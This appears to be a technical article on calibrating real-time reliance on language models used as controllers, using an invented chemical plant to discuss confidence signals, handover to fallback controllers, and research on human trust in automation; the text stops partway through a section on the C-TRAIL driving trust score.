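# Real-time trust calibration for language model decisions: confidence signals and handing control to a fallback

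## Relying on a language model that is in control

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. People first used these models to answer questions and write drafts. Engineers now also connect them to machines and other software, so that a model's output moves a robot, changes a vehicle's route, adjusts an industrial process or runs a command on a computer. The output is often good but sometimes wrong, and a wrong output tends to read as fluently as a right one.

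Real-time trust calibration is the attempt to estimate, while such a system runs, how far it should currently rely on the model, and to act on that estimate. It requires a confidence signal, which is a number that estimates the probability of a specified good outcome, and a fallback, which takes over when the system stops relying on the model. The fallback can be a conventional controller, a stop routine, another model or a person. A handover is the transfer of control from the model to the fallback, or back.

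Work on this problem builds on two older bodies of research. Since the 1980s, researchers have studied how people who supervise autopilots, process plants and decision aids rely on them too much or too little. Engineers have also long built reliable systems from unreliable parts. Samani and Atkeson (2026), in *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility*, give some examples: several versions of a program vote, so that the majority overrules a faulty one, and an adaptive Kalman filter (a standard method for combining noisy measurements) gives less weight to a sensor whose readings look uncertain. They propose treating a language model as another imperfect component.

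### An invented plant

Suppose a chemical plant makes its product in a heated tank, in eight-hour batches. Some of the raw material never reacts if the tank is too cool, and by-products spoil the batch if it is too hot. A conventional feedback loop reads the temperature every second and moves the valves to hold the tank at a target temperature, normally around 80 degrees, and the feed at a target rate.

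A language model, not the loop, chooses the targets every five minutes. It receives the recent measurements, the operators' log and the production order, takes about twenty seconds to answer, and returns two numbers. Each batch is one episode (a complete attempt at a task) and contains 96 of these decisions. The tank needs about twenty minutes to settle at a new temperature, so the model makes several more decisions before anyone can see the effect of one.

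A conventional supervisor can set the same two targets from fixed tables and rules. It cannot read the log, its targets are conservative, and on an ordinary day it gets less product from the same feed. A small switching program determines whether the model's targets or the conventional supervisor's reach the loop. An interlock with its own thermometer cuts the heating at 95 degrees, regardless of which one set the target. That limit is a safety condition, which means it is checked independently of the model and of any confidence signal.

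The plant is made up but the arrangement is ordinary. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, a survey of language models in control systems, find the same division of labour in work on driving, robotics and communication networks: the model acts as a slow supervisor above a fast conventional controller. Language models answer too slowly for the inner loop, and they bring no stability guarantee of their own. In a simplified form of Du and Chan's notation, the fast loop computes

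$$u(t)=\kappa\big(x(t);\,\theta_k\big),\qquad t_k\le t<t_{k+1}$$

where $x(t)$ is the measured state of the plant, $u(t)$ the valve commands, and $\theta_k$ the pair of targets from the model's $k$-th call. The targets stay fixed between calls, and if a call fails the old ones remain in force. Du and Chan then split each output into the ideal targets and an error, $\theta_k=\theta_k^*+\delta_k$. If a change in the targets can never move the valve commands by more than $L$ times its own size, the error moves them by at most $L\lVert\delta_k\rVert$.

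Small errors in the targets do limited harm, provided that the loop would be stable with the right targets. Du and Chan call this a design template, not a theorem, because each plant needs its own assumptions. It also gives little assurance about large errors. If the target temperature is badly wrong, a fast loop that works perfectly will still bring the tank to that temperature and hold it there.

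### How a controller differs from an adviser

Here, a controller is the component whose output decides what the system does next. In the plant, the model is the controller because it sets the targets. If it only made suggestions and an operator typed in the targets, a bad suggestion that the operator ignored would have no effect on the tank.

Samani and Atkeson cite a 2023 experiment by Valmeekam and colleagues as a case where a language model's mistakes did little harm. GPT-4 wrote plans for rearranging toy blocks, and a separate program checked each plan against the rules before any robot moved. Only 40 of 100 first attempts were valid, but 88 were valid after GPT-4 revised the faulty plans using the checker's comments. The initial 40% success rate was tolerable because no blocks moved while the plans were being checked and revised.

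A controller's actions, by contrast, change the state it meets next. If the model misreads a log entry and sets the tank four degrees too high, its next prompt will describe a warmer tank and more by-product. It may correct the error, or it may treat the higher temperature as normal for this batch and carry on. Either way, it now faces a situation that its own earlier output created and that quite possibly nobody tested. Samani and Atkeson warn that a reliability estimate holds only for the model, the machine and the kinds of input that produced the evidence. For an adviser, this matters mostly when the outside world changes, but a controller's own actions can also take it outside the tested range.

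The plant also keeps running while an operator decides whether to trust the model. Someone using a model as an adviser can stop and think, but if an operator here spends ten minutes wondering whether the last targets made sense, the control loop keeps applying them or the model replaces them twice. Even without any hesitation, each pair of targets is based on the plant's state twenty seconds earlier, which is why Du and Chan treat the model's response time as a delay in the control loop. A handover also takes time, and the fallback receives the tank in whatever condition it has reached by then.

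These differences change what "reliable" should mean. Samani and Atkeson would judge a planner by how often its plans are valid. They would judge a controller by how often its commands lead to a defined failure over repeated use, and they want engineers to record each command as the model issued it, before any filter alters it. Otherwise, if the model commands 120 degrees and an interlock saves the batch by cutting the heating at 95, the model gets credit for what the interlock did.

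Handing control to a fallback is only one way to rely less on a model. Samani and Atkeson list others that suit a controller: blending the model's command with a standard one, checking each command before execution, limiting how far a command can move the machine, or dropping a command partway through. All of these methods require the system to have something else it can rely on more.

### Trust, trustworthiness, reliance and confidence

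People use these four words almost interchangeably in everyday speech, and this has weakened a good deal of research. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), the most influential review of the older work, defines trust as an attitude, namely a person's expectation that an agent will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of letting the agent's output take effect. Lee and See connect the two with a chain borrowed from Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow.

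Circumstances often prevent operators from relying on a language model they trust. A plant operator may think highly of the model and want it back in charge after a repair, but if the batch has ten minutes left and the restart checks take fifteen, the conventional supervisor finishes the job. Lee and See describe such operators, who trust the automation and intend to use it but lack the time to engage it.

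Reliance without trust is at least as common. The night operator considers the model erratic but leaves it on because three alarms are sounding in the next unit and nobody is free to run the tank by hand. Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2022), drawing on earlier research, report in *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* that an operator under a very high workload will probably use an automated assistant even without trusting it. Anyone who infers trust from the usage log will wrongly conclude that the night operator trusts the model.

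A controller's trustworthiness is how well it actually performs its task in the current conditions. Hobbs and colleagues adopt a definition that also includes the authority people have given the system and the consequences of what it might do. Under this definition, a model allowed to shift the target by one degree needs less competence to be trustworthy than one allowed to shift it by thirty. People can trust a controller too little or too much. Lee and See cite paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them. They also cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew kept trusting the navigation system while it was malfunctioning. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground.

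"Confidence" is the most ambiguous of the four terms. Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, point out that Mayer and colleagues, whose 1995 account of trust in organisations underlies much of the field, use the word only for situations where nothing is at risk. Other researchers speak of an operator's self-confidence, meaning belief in their own ability to do the job by hand. A confidence signal differs from both because it is a number that a program computes, and it can be high when it should be low. If the tank's main thermometer sticks at 80 degrees, the model's input looks normal and the signal may read 0.97 while the tank overheats. The next decision is then far less trustworthy, but the signal doesn't show this and nobody's attitude has changed.

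### Where the idea of calibrated trust comes from

In the 1980s, much of the worry about automation was about people who trusted it blindly or would not trust it at all. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi et al., 2023) traces the attempt to address both worries together to a model that Muir published in 1987. The model described how trust between people and machines changes over time, with the aim of calibrating users' trust in decision aids. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) takes from Muir's work the standard that later researchers adopted, which is that a user's trust should correspond exactly to what the system can do and how well it performs. Trust above that level is called overtrust, and trust below it is called undertrust. More trust is therefore not always better, but Mehrotra and colleagues note that research on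 calibrating trust grew slowly compared with research on promoting it.

Experiments soon showed that calibrated belief in a system's reliability was not enough to make people rely on it accordingly. In 1994 Bauhs and Cooke gave users information about an expert system, a program that offers specialist advice. According to Mehrotra and colleagues, the information helped users judge the system's reliability but hardly affected their willingness to take its advice. In the same year Lee and Moray found part of the reason in a simulated plant. According to Visser and colleagues, operators left the automation off when they trusted it less than they trusted themselves.

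In Muir's later experiments with Moray, which Lee and See review, the automation's worst behaviour affected people's trust the most. A small fault with unpredictable effects damaged trust more than a large, constant one, presumably because operators can learn to work around a constant error. People also checked automation less often when they trusted it highly, so their trust could keep growing despite occasional faults they never saw.

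In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named three ways that the use of automation goes wrong: misuse, disuse and abuse. They defined use as voluntarily switching automation on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, which leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting it, and they gave false alarms as a common cause. Designers set the alarm without considering how rare the dangerous condition is, so most alarms are false and people stop heeding them. Abuse occurs when designers or managers automate a function without considering the people around it, who are left to do whatever the machine does not.

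Kraus et al. write that calibrated trust shows itself in the absence of misuse and disuse, which seems too strong. The night operator with three alarms may judge the model perfectly and still rely on it too much. Lee and See write that trust guides reliance but does not completely determine it, and the evidence from Bauhs and Cooke fits this weaker claim better.

Lee and See also asked what good trust requires beyond the right overall level. They identified three properties, one of which they divided in two. Each corresponds closely to something a machine's confidence signal needs.

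| A person's trust (Lee and See) | A confidence signal | The plant without it |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration: the level of trust matches the automation's capability | Calibration: of the decisions given 0.9, nine in ten turn out well | The signal reads 0.99 for decisions of which one in ten goes wrong |
| Resolution: differences in capability produce differences in trust | Discrimination: decisions that turn out well get higher values than those that turn out badly | The signal reads 0.96 at every step, which is right on average and no help in choosing when to switch |
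| Functional specificity: trust attaches to a particular function or mode | A value for the kind of decision at hand | One figure for "the model" hides good feed rates and poor temperatures |
| Temporal specificity: trust follows momentary changes in capability | A value for this step | Last month's average stays on the screen while an unusual feed enters the tank |

The match is not exact. A person who circles "6 out of 7" on a trust questionnaire has not stated a probability, so there is no frequency to compare the answer with. Anyone with enough records can check a confidence signal of 0.9, which is an advantage over the questionnaire. Resolution and discrimination also differ. A signal might move only between 0.90 and 0.92 but always give bad decisions the lower values. It would discriminate perfectly, and a program that switches to the fallback at 0.91 could use it. Lee and See would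 call a person's trust poorly resolved if it varied this little, because large differences in capability would barely change it.

Temporal specificity deserves more attention than it usually gets. Lee and See report that a first-order differential equation describes how operators' trust changes after a fault. The simplest equation of that kind is

$$\frac{dT}{dt}=\frac{C(t)-T(t)}{\tau}$$

where $T$ is trust, $C$ is the level that the automation's present capability would justify, and $\tau$ is a time constant. After a sudden drop in capability, trust covers about 63% of the distance in a time $\tau$. In Lee and Moray's data a time-series equation of this type accounted for between 60% and 86% of the variance in the overall pattern of operators' reliance. Put $\tau$ at half an hour and the plant's operator lets six decisions through before trust has fallen even two-thirds of the way. Lee and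 See add that such a lag behaves like a delay in any feedback system. Reliance becomes unstable, because people come off the automation after it has recovered and return to it just before it fails again. A confidence signal that averages recent outcomes has the same equation inside it and will have the same trouble.

### When a program does the relying

In the plant, a switching program makes the choice, so most of this psychology does not apply. The program follows a rule, such as "use the conventional supervisor when the signal is below 0.9". Workload, pride in one's own skill, frustration over a recent failure and a personal stake in the batch do not affect it. The people who chose 0.9 do have a stake in the batch, so overtrust and undertrust are still present in the design, where a mistake repeats at every step until somebody changes the number.

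*Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* sorts operators' bad choices between automatic and manual control by cause. Operators may not realize that both options are available, may misjudge how well each would perform, or may knowingly pick the worse one. A program that evaluates its rule every five minutes checks every option its designers gave it and follows its own estimates. This removes the first and third causes, so the program can choose badly only if its estimates are wrong.

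A human operator can use more than the confidence signal to decide whether to trust a model. Lee and See distinguish trust based on how the automation has performed, how it works, and what its designers built it for. An operator who has just learned that the model was not trained on this kind of feed can take control before it produces a bad result. Operators also use cues that no one has connected to the system. One man in Zuboff's 1988 study of computerised workplaces recalled judging a boiler by its sound and the colour of the fire, and he felt uneasy in a control room without them. The switching program has only the confidence signal and whatever other inputs its designers connected, so it cannot respond to a problem that none of them detects.

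Lee and See observe that operators can watch an automated warning system without obeying it, but can watch an automatic pump controller only by letting it run the pump. They suggest this as one reason why trust in repaired automation fails to recover fully. Samani and Atkeson point out that programs have the same difficulty, because they get outcome data only for the contributions they use or check. If the switching program sends most decisions about unusual feeds to the conventional supervisor, the records will contain almost nothing about how the model handles them, and a later, better model will look no better. Their general remedy is to keep sampling, for instance by giving each source a random share of the decisions. In a running plant every such sample is a real batch, so they also allow evidence from tests before deployment and from simulators that engineers have checked against reality.

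### The argument for switching on a confidence signal

The case for letting a program switch on a confidence signal can be set out as five premises and a conclusion.

1. The number refers to the outcome that matters.
2. Evidence for it is available in time.
3. Tests show that it is calibrated and that it discriminates.
4. It stays so in use.
5. When it is low, an available fallback does better and can take over in time.

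Therefore switching on it reduces expected loss.

Each premise can fail while the others hold. A signal might accurately estimate the probability that the model's answer has the right format, or that the tank will be within limits in five minutes, when the owner cares about the finished batch. A probability's horizon is how far ahead the predicted outcome lies. A laboratory analysis might show conclusively whether the product is good, but arrive after the batch has ended. A signal that passed its tests can also fail months later when the supplier of the raw material changes.

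A numerical example shows how the conclusion depends on the premises. Suppose the model makes 1,000 decisions, one per step, over about ten batches. Count each bad outcome as a loss of 100 units, and each step under the conventional supervisor as a loss of 5 units, for lost product and the trouble of switching. Suppose also that the signal is low on 100 steps and high on 900. With the model in control, 30 of the low-signal steps and 9 of the high-signal steps end badly. With the conventional supervisor in control, 10 of the low-signal steps and 18 of the high-signal steps would end badly.

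| Policy | Bad outcomes | Loss from bad outcomes | Cost of using the fallback | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model always in control | 39 | 3,900 | 0 | 3,900 |
| Switch when the signal is low | 19 | 1,900 | 500 | 2,400 |
| Same, but the fallback also fails on 30 of the low steps | 39 | 3,900 | 500 | 4,400 |
| Switch on 100 steps chosen at random | 37.9 | 3,790 | 500 | 4,290 |
| Conventional supervisor always in control | 28 | 2,800 | 5,000 | 7,800 |

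Switching saves 1,500 units here, all of it on the low-confidence steps, where the model loses an average of 30 units per step and the fallback loses 15. Using an uninformative signal amounts to switching at random, which is worse than never switching.

Designers are most likely to overlook the row in which the fallback also fails on 30 of the low-confidence steps. The confidence signal is as good as before, and every low value is warranted, but acting on it still loses money because the steps that are hard for the model are also hard for the conventional supervisor. A strange feed, for example, may well cause both to fail. Facts about the model alone therefore cannot justify a handover. Lee and Moray's operators were right to compare the automation with their own ability, even when they misjudged the comparison.

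The model keeps 90% of the decisions in this example, a share known as coverage. Of the 100 handovers, 70 are unnecessary in hindsight, since the model would have done fine. A human operator would probably begin to ignore alarms if seven in ten were false, as Parasuraman and Riley describe. The switching program keeps handing over control, which is right in this example because the harm it prevents outweighs the harm from unnecessary handovers.

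The table assumes that a handover at one of the 1,000 steps doesn't affect the others, which isn't true of any real controller. In the plant, the conventional supervisor hands back the tank in a different state than the model would have produced, and the model's next decisions start from that state. Switching on the signal therefore changes the mix of situations in which it has to work. A signal that passes the tests may still behave differently in use, even if the feed, the weather and the model stay the same.

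The argument is also limited because it only compares switching with leaving the model in control throughout. Whether the model should have control at all depends on the high steps, where it has to outperform the conventional supervisor by enough to justify using it. It does so easily with these invented costs. If running the conventional supervisor cost nothing extra, the supervisor would do better than the model over the whole run, with 28 bad outcomes against 39, but switching would still do better than either.

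There is little direct evidence for the conclusion so far. Samani and Atkeson call the work on adapting reliance on language models "emerging but limited", though the comparisons they review favour adapting. In one, an optimisation program called BORA asked a language model for suggestions only when its own search had stalled, and sooner if earlier suggestions had helped. The best values it found were up to 67% higher than those found by an optimiser that relied on the model alone. The other comparisons involve similar optimisation problems, simulated robots looking for objects, routing queries between models and checking Sudoku moves. In most of these, a bad suggestion wastes a trial or a query but doesn't affect the next one, whereas a bad decision in the tank leaves the water four degrees too warm when the next decision is made.

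## What a confidence number should be the probability of

Suppose a screen in the plant's control room shows 0.93 beside the model's latest targets. The number is useful only if somebody can say what has a 93% chance of happening. The argument for switching begins with the premise that this is the outcome that matters, and designers have at least four events to choose from:

- The command is correct, meaning that these are the right two targets for the tank now.
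- No defined failure follows within a stated horizon. Say the failure is a tank temperature above 88 degrees and the horizon is one hour.
- The whole episode succeeds, so the finished batch passes its laboratory analysis.
- The model does better from here than the fallback would.

On a quiet day all four are likely, and a signal for one would pass for a signal for any other. They disagree in cases like these:

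| Situation | Command correct? | No failure within the hour? | Batch passes? | Model better than the supervisor from here? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model sets one target two degrees too high and corrects it five minutes later | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The model sets the right target, but overheating in hour two has already spoiled the batch | Yes | Yes | No | No, neither can save it |
| The target creeps up by a degree an hour | Hard to say | Yes | No | No |
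| A cooling valve sticks, and the model reads this in the log and limits the damage | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The wrong target in the top row does no harm because it is corrected after five minutes and the tank takes twenty to settle. A signal for command correctness should be low there, and a program that used it to trigger a handover would switch control for no benefit. In the spoiled batch, the same signal should stay high until the laboratory rejects the product. The stuck valve is the most difficult case because any forecast of failure is right, but the conventional supervisor cannot read the log and would run the tank into the interlock, ruining the next batch as well.

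### Whether the command is correct

Researchers developed most confidence measures for question answering, where a question usually has one right answer that someone can look up. A controller seldom has such an answer to check against. Targets of 79.5 and 80.5 degrees may both lead to good batches, with slightly different feed rates. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) argues that the correctness of a single step in a long task is ill-defined. Many paths reach the goal, so several actions can be right, and only the eventual outcome can serve as a label. This goes a little too far, since a target of 120 degrees is wrong on any path. But a rule check can catch that kind of command without a confidence signal, and the commands that do need a signal mostly have no obvious right answer.

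Designers who cannot check correctness tend to ask the model a related question instead. *Last Step Matters* (2026) studies agents, which are language models that work through a task by calling other software. One of its prompts asked for the model's confidence that a step "will yield high-value, relevant information". That is a sensible question about a search query, but it does not cover whether the final answer is correct, since an agent can retrieve relevant pages at every step and still write a wrong answer.

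*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) describes an episode in which every call to other software returned a success code, the shopping cart matched the list, and the calendar entry existed. The agent stated a confidence of 0.90, but the task failed. According to the note stored with this episode, success codes do not verify that the intended result was achieved. In the plant, the equivalent of a success code is the loop's acknowledgement that it has received the new targets.

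### Whether a defined failure follows

Samani and Atkeson distinguish a reliability question from the reliability quantity that answers it. Both depend on the model's job. When GPT-4 judged plans for moving toy blocks, the question was how often it accepted invalid plans and rejected valid ones, which takes two quantities to answer. It accepted 38 of 45 invalid plans and rejected 1 of 55 valid ones. A single accuracy figure, 61 correct verdicts in 100, doesn't show that 38 of the 39 errors were invalid plans it accepted.

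For a controller, the relevant quantity is the probability that a command, or a sequence of commands, leads to a defined failure. Estimating it requires defining failure and choosing whether to count single commands or sequences, but it doesn't require deciding what the ideal targets were. The choice of unit matters a lot in the plant. One target lasts five minutes and can hardly take the tank to 88 degrees by itself, but the twelve targets in an hour easily can, so a model that regularly overheats the tank could look almost perfect if failures are counted per command.

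The figure also depends on recording each command before any filter acts on it. Suppose engineers test 200 one-hour sequences and the interlock cuts the heating in six of them. Without the interlock, all six would have ended in the defined failure, which is now a tank above 95 degrees. The model's failure probability is therefore 6/200, or 0.03, although the model and interlock together failed 0 times in 200.

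To get the 0.03, engineers must find out what a command would have done without the filter. Samani and Atkeson accept physical trials where these are safe, or a simulation validated for the operating conditions. In the plant, counting every interlock trip as a failure would be simpler, since a trip is costly anyway.

A short horizon is practical because the outcome is known an hour later and each batch supplies several cases. An hour is long enough to see how a target affects the temperature, but by-product accumulates over the whole batch, and a confidence number that covers only one hour can miss this. The creeping target in the table can therefore pass every hourly test before the laboratory rejects the product.

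### Why step probabilities do not multiply into an episode probability

Hathidara avoids the problem of a short horizon by defining confidence as the probability that the episode succeeds given everything up to now:

$$c_t\approx \Pr(Y=1\mid h_t)$$

Here $Y=1$ means that the episode ends in success, and $h_t$ is the history of inputs, actions and feedback up to step $t$. Hathidara then trains a model to output this probability. Multiplying step confidences instead would take less effort but may give the wrong probability. If fifty independent steps each succeed with probability 0.99, the probability that all succeed is $0.99^{50}=0.605$. For the plant's 96 decisions, it is 0.381.

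Multiplying assumes independence, and there is little reason to expect it from one model working on one tank. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, write the joint probability for two steps as

$$\Pr(Y_1=1,\,Y_2=1)=p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two success probabilities and $\rho$ is the correlation between the outcomes. With both at 0.9, this is $0.81+0.09\rho$. If the steps always fail together, $\rho=1$ and they succeed jointly with probability 0.90. If they never fail together, $\rho$ is $-1/9$ and the answer is 0.80. Independence gives 0.81.

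For two steps, the range of possible success rates for a whole batch is narrow enough to ignore. When each step succeeds 99% of the time, the range is 0.50 to 0.99 for fifty steps and 0.04 to 0.99 for 96 steps. The rate for 96 steps is 0.04 if every failure falls in a different batch, so that 96% of batches contain one, and 0.99 if all the failures fall in the same 1% of batches. A log that shows 99% success at each step is compatible with either case.

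Perfect calibration at each step does not determine the probability that the whole episode succeeds. Lin and colleagues prove this with an example in which one coin flip decides both steps. Each step succeeds with probability 1/2, and the signal is correctly 0.5 at both. The episode succeeds half the time if both steps succeed on heads, but never if one succeeds on heads and the other on tails. The product of the two signals is 1/4 in both cases.

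They define a step signal as calibrated if $\Pr(Y_t=1\mid c_t=p)=p$, where $Y_t$ records whether step $t$ succeeded. This definition places no condition on how the outcomes of different steps are related. An episode signal $\hat R(h_t)$ is calibrated if $\Pr(Y=1\mid \hat R(h_t)=r)=r$ at every checkpoint $t$ separately, so underconfidence early in an episode cannot cancel out overconfidence later. They also build a calibration metric on these checkpoints.

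There is a product that works. Let $q_t$ be the probability that step $t$ succeeds given that every earlier step did. If the episode succeeds exactly when all $T$ steps succeed, its reliability is

$$R=\prod_{t=1}^{T} q_t$$

whatever the dependence between steps. The mistake is to use the ordinary success rates $p_t$ in place of $q_t$. Lin and colleagues calculate the resulting error by swapping one factor at a time:

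$$R-\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_t=\sum_{k=2}^{T}\Big(\prod_{t<k}q_t\Big)(q_k-p_k)\Big(\prod_{t>k}p_t\Big),\qquad q_k-p_k=\rho_k\,s_k\sqrt{\frac{1}{R_{k-1}}-1}$$

$R_{k-1}$ is the probability of a clean record before step $k$, $\rho_k$ is the correlation between that clean record and success at step $k$, and $s_k$ is the standard deviation of the outcome at step $k$, which depends only on $p_k$. The square root is 1/3 when 90% of runs are still clean, 1 when 50% are, and 2 when 20% are. The same correlation therefore produces a larger error late in a long episode, when fewer runs are still clean. The absolute error is at most the sum of the gaps $|q_k-p_k|$. For a representative 20-step run, this bound exceeds 1 once the correlations reach about 0.13, and it is then uninformative because a probability cannot be off by more than 1.

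Lin and colleagues measured this kind of dependence for two models in ALFWorld, a text-based simulator of household tasks, and found positive correlations in both. Beyond the first few steps, the product of success rates was lower than the true chance of making no errors. The evidence from chained questions was much weaker, with a small positive correlation in one of four conditions. When errors cluster, the product is a cautious estimate. If the product of an agent's stated confidences is far too high, clustering cannot be the whole explanation, and the stated confidences are suspect.

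In the plant, one failed step does not necessarily ruin the episode, although all of the above assumes it does. The model can set a poor target, correct it at the next call and still make a good batch. The 0.381 from 96 independent decisions is the probability that every command is correct, and the share of good batches could be much higher.

Lin and colleagues discuss another labeling rule that avoids this difficulty, in which a step counts as a success if the episode can still succeed after it. Under this rule, the corrected target in the table is a success and the right target in the spoiled batch is a failure. These labels multiply correctly by construction. But assigning one while the tank is running requires knowing whether the batch can still be saved, which is as hard to estimate as the episode probability. Step labels that combine properly are usually hard to observe.

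### When the fallback would fail too

Handing over may not help even when the episode has a low probability of success. The model may be controlling the batch badly, or the order may have been too difficult from the start for any controller to fill. In the plant's worked figures, the same handovers saved or lost money depending on how often the conventional supervisor failed on those steps.

Lin and colleagues define the quantity that distinguishes these cases, the intervention advantage of an action $i$ at history $h_t$:

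$$A_i(h_t)=\mathbb{E}[U\mid \mathrm{do}(i),h_t]-\mathbb{E}[U\mid \text{continue},h_t]$$

$U$ is the value of the outcome minus costs. The notation $\mathrm{do}(i)$ means the system carries out $i$ at this point, regardless of the circumstances in which people usually choose it. Operators mostly take over when a batch is already going wrong, so simply comparing those batches with the others would make taking over look harmful. Lin and colleagues add that equal risks can differ in how easily the damage can be undone. An agent can close a file it opened by mistake, but it cannot take back an email it sent to the wrong person.

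The definition comes from *Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026), which illustrates it with two states that both have a failure score of 0.82. A stronger model can rescue one of them, but the other can't be rescued, so it is best to quit.

One study tested how often states with similar failure scores have different best actions. It replayed ALFWorld runs up to a chosen point, then tried continuing, handing over to an expert, and quitting from the same state. Among states with a failure score above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% and quitting was best in 48%. These two kinds of state were mixed together across the range of scores, so no threshold could separate them.

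Recalibrating the score does not separate them either. Zhang and colleagues applied Platt scaling, which fits a smooth curve that maps raw scores to probabilities, and cut one confidence score's calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006. Its regret, the average shortfall from the best available action, stayed at 0.318. An increasing curve preserves the order of the scores, so a threshold on the recalibrated scores can only select groups of states that a threshold on the raw scores could already select.

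Training the signal to predict the value obtained by handing over, instead of whether the agent fails if it continues, reduced regret from 0.513 to 0.094 with the same inputs and the same kind of predictor. Predicting the values of continuing and handing over together reduced it further, to 0.069.

These comparisons used an ideal expert as the fallback. Zhang and colleagues then ran 300 new tasks with GPT-5.4 as the fallback. Using the failure score to decide when to switch handed over 48% of episodes and gave a 37% success rate. A controller trained on the outcomes of interventions handed over 35% and had a 45% success rate. Handing over every episode gave a 40% success rate. The result is encouraging but modest, since the trained controller's average utility was only 0.030 higher than that of quitting at the first decision, and Zhang and colleagues give no interval for this margin.

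The advantage was also small on two sets of reasoning questions, where the intervention was the same model checking its own answer. On one set, the intervention was probably too weak for any switching rule to make much difference. On the other, the failure score seems to have provided most of the information needed to decide when to switch.

The model's failure probability is therefore enough for choosing when to hand over if the fallback succeeds equally often in every state. Handing over then helps most at the steps where the model is most likely to fail. A stop routine that works from any state nearly meets this condition. The conventional supervisor in the plant does not, because some feeds cause errors in both the supervisor and the model.

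An intervention can also spoil an episode that would have gone well. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) tested a critic that predicted failures very well, scoring a failing case as more likely to fail than a succeeding one about 94% of the time. When the critic raised an alarm, the system undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On one set of questions, this lowered one model's success rate by about 26 percentage points and had almost no effect on another's.

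Intervening changes the success rate by $pr-(1-p)d$, where $p$ is the failure rate without intervention, $r$ is the share of failing episodes that intervention rescues and $d$ is the share of succeeding episodes that it ruins. Intervening therefore helps only when $p>d/(r+d)$. In Vasudev and colleagues' ALFWorld pilot, $r$ was about 12% and $d$ about 56%, so intervening was worthwhile only if the agent failed more than 82% of the time. The agent failed about 89% of the time, and the best result over the full set of tasks was a gain of 2.8 points. These interventions were not handovers, since the agent stayed in control, but a fallback that takes over a half-finished batch can also ruin one that would have succeeded.

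The probability that the model does better than the fallback is not quite the right number either, because it does not reflect how much better or worse the model does. On the plant's low-signal steps, the model succeeds 70% of the time, and each success beats the supervisor by at least the 5 units that a supervised step costs. The probability that the model does better is therefore at least 0.70, but handing over still saves money on average because each bad outcome costs 100. A program that waited until the model was more likely than not to do worse would never switch.

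The program needs the expected difference in cost between leaving the model in control and handing control to the fallback. The most practical way to get it is probably to estimate the probability of the same failure in each case, then apply the costs.

### Stating the number in full

An engineer could write out the plant's signal as a probability of 0.93 that the tank stays below 88 degrees until 15:05, given the measurements, log and order available at 14:05. This assumes the current model version, feed from the usual supplier, and the model setting every target until 15:05. The full statement specifies the event, the time horizon, the conditions, and who or what controls the tank during that hour. If any of these changes, the probability can change even if nothing in the tank has.

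Designers most often leave out the last of these. The probability that a batch succeeds could assume that the model stays in control to the end, that it stays in control until the signal next falls, or that an experienced operator is watching. Suppose the records come from a trial in which operators took over whenever they became worried. Few batches failed, so a signal fitted to those records will be high even in the situations where the operators stepped in. If the plant then removes the operators because the signal is high, the signal will no longer be accurate.

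Careful experiments can contain the same ambiguity. In Zhang and colleagues' training data, "continue" meant the agent ran to the end of the episode, but in their live test it meant the agent took one more step before the controller chose again. If the controller chooses well, taking one more step is worth at least as much as running to the end, because the controller can still hand over later. A signal that estimates the value of running to the end will therefore tend to recommend handing over slightly too early.

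The conditions also include the information used to compute the number. A probability based only on the tank's temperature and one based on both the temperature and the log can differ at the same moment even if both are calibrated.

### A trust score with no event

Many systems compute a number that looks like a probability without specifying what it is the probability of. *C-TRAIL* (Cui, Tang and colleagues, 2026) is an unusually clear example because the paper includes the whole calculation. C-TRAIL plans the path of a car in simulated and recorded traffic. At each planning step, it asks a language model five times where each nearby vehicle is relative to the car (ahead, left and behind, and so on) and which of five actions to take. A search program then simulates sequences of actions and chooses one. The search program is the controller, and a trust score sets how much weight it gives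 the language model's advice.

For each nearby vehicle $i$, let $p_k$ be the share of the five answers that name relation $k$. The first part of the score measures how far the answers agree:

$$c_i=\max_k p_k-0.3\,H(p),\qquad H(p)=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$$

$H$ is the entropy, which is zero when all the answers are the same and grows as they spread out. Five identical answers give 1. With natural logarithms, a four-to-one split gives about 0.65 and a three-to-two split about 0.40. Five different answers give −0.28, so the result can fall outside the range from 0 to 1.

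C-TRAIL averages this over the vehicles to get $c_{\text{llm}}$. It then multiplies the result by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on whether the recommended action is physically plausible:

$$C=c_{\text{llm}}\cdot\sigma\big(\kappa(c_{\text{kin}}-\eta)\big)$$

Here $c_{\text{kin}}$ combines checks on speed, acceleration, heading and lane, $\eta$ is a threshold, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve with steepness $\kappa$. Five identical wrong answers about a lorry's position still give $c_i=1$, and the plausibility factor won't correct this if the recommended action is physically possible. A designer could also raise or lower every score by choosing another $\kappa$, even if the traffic and answers stayed the same.

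After each action, C-TRAIL updates the agreement part of the score using the reward $r_t$, which is low after a collision or an uncomfortable manoeuvre:

$$c_i^{t+1}=\gamma_t\big[m\,\tilde c_i+(1-m)\,c_i^{t}\big]+(1-\gamma_t)\,0.5,\qquad \gamma_t=0.95+0.05\,\sigma(\kappa_r r_t)$$

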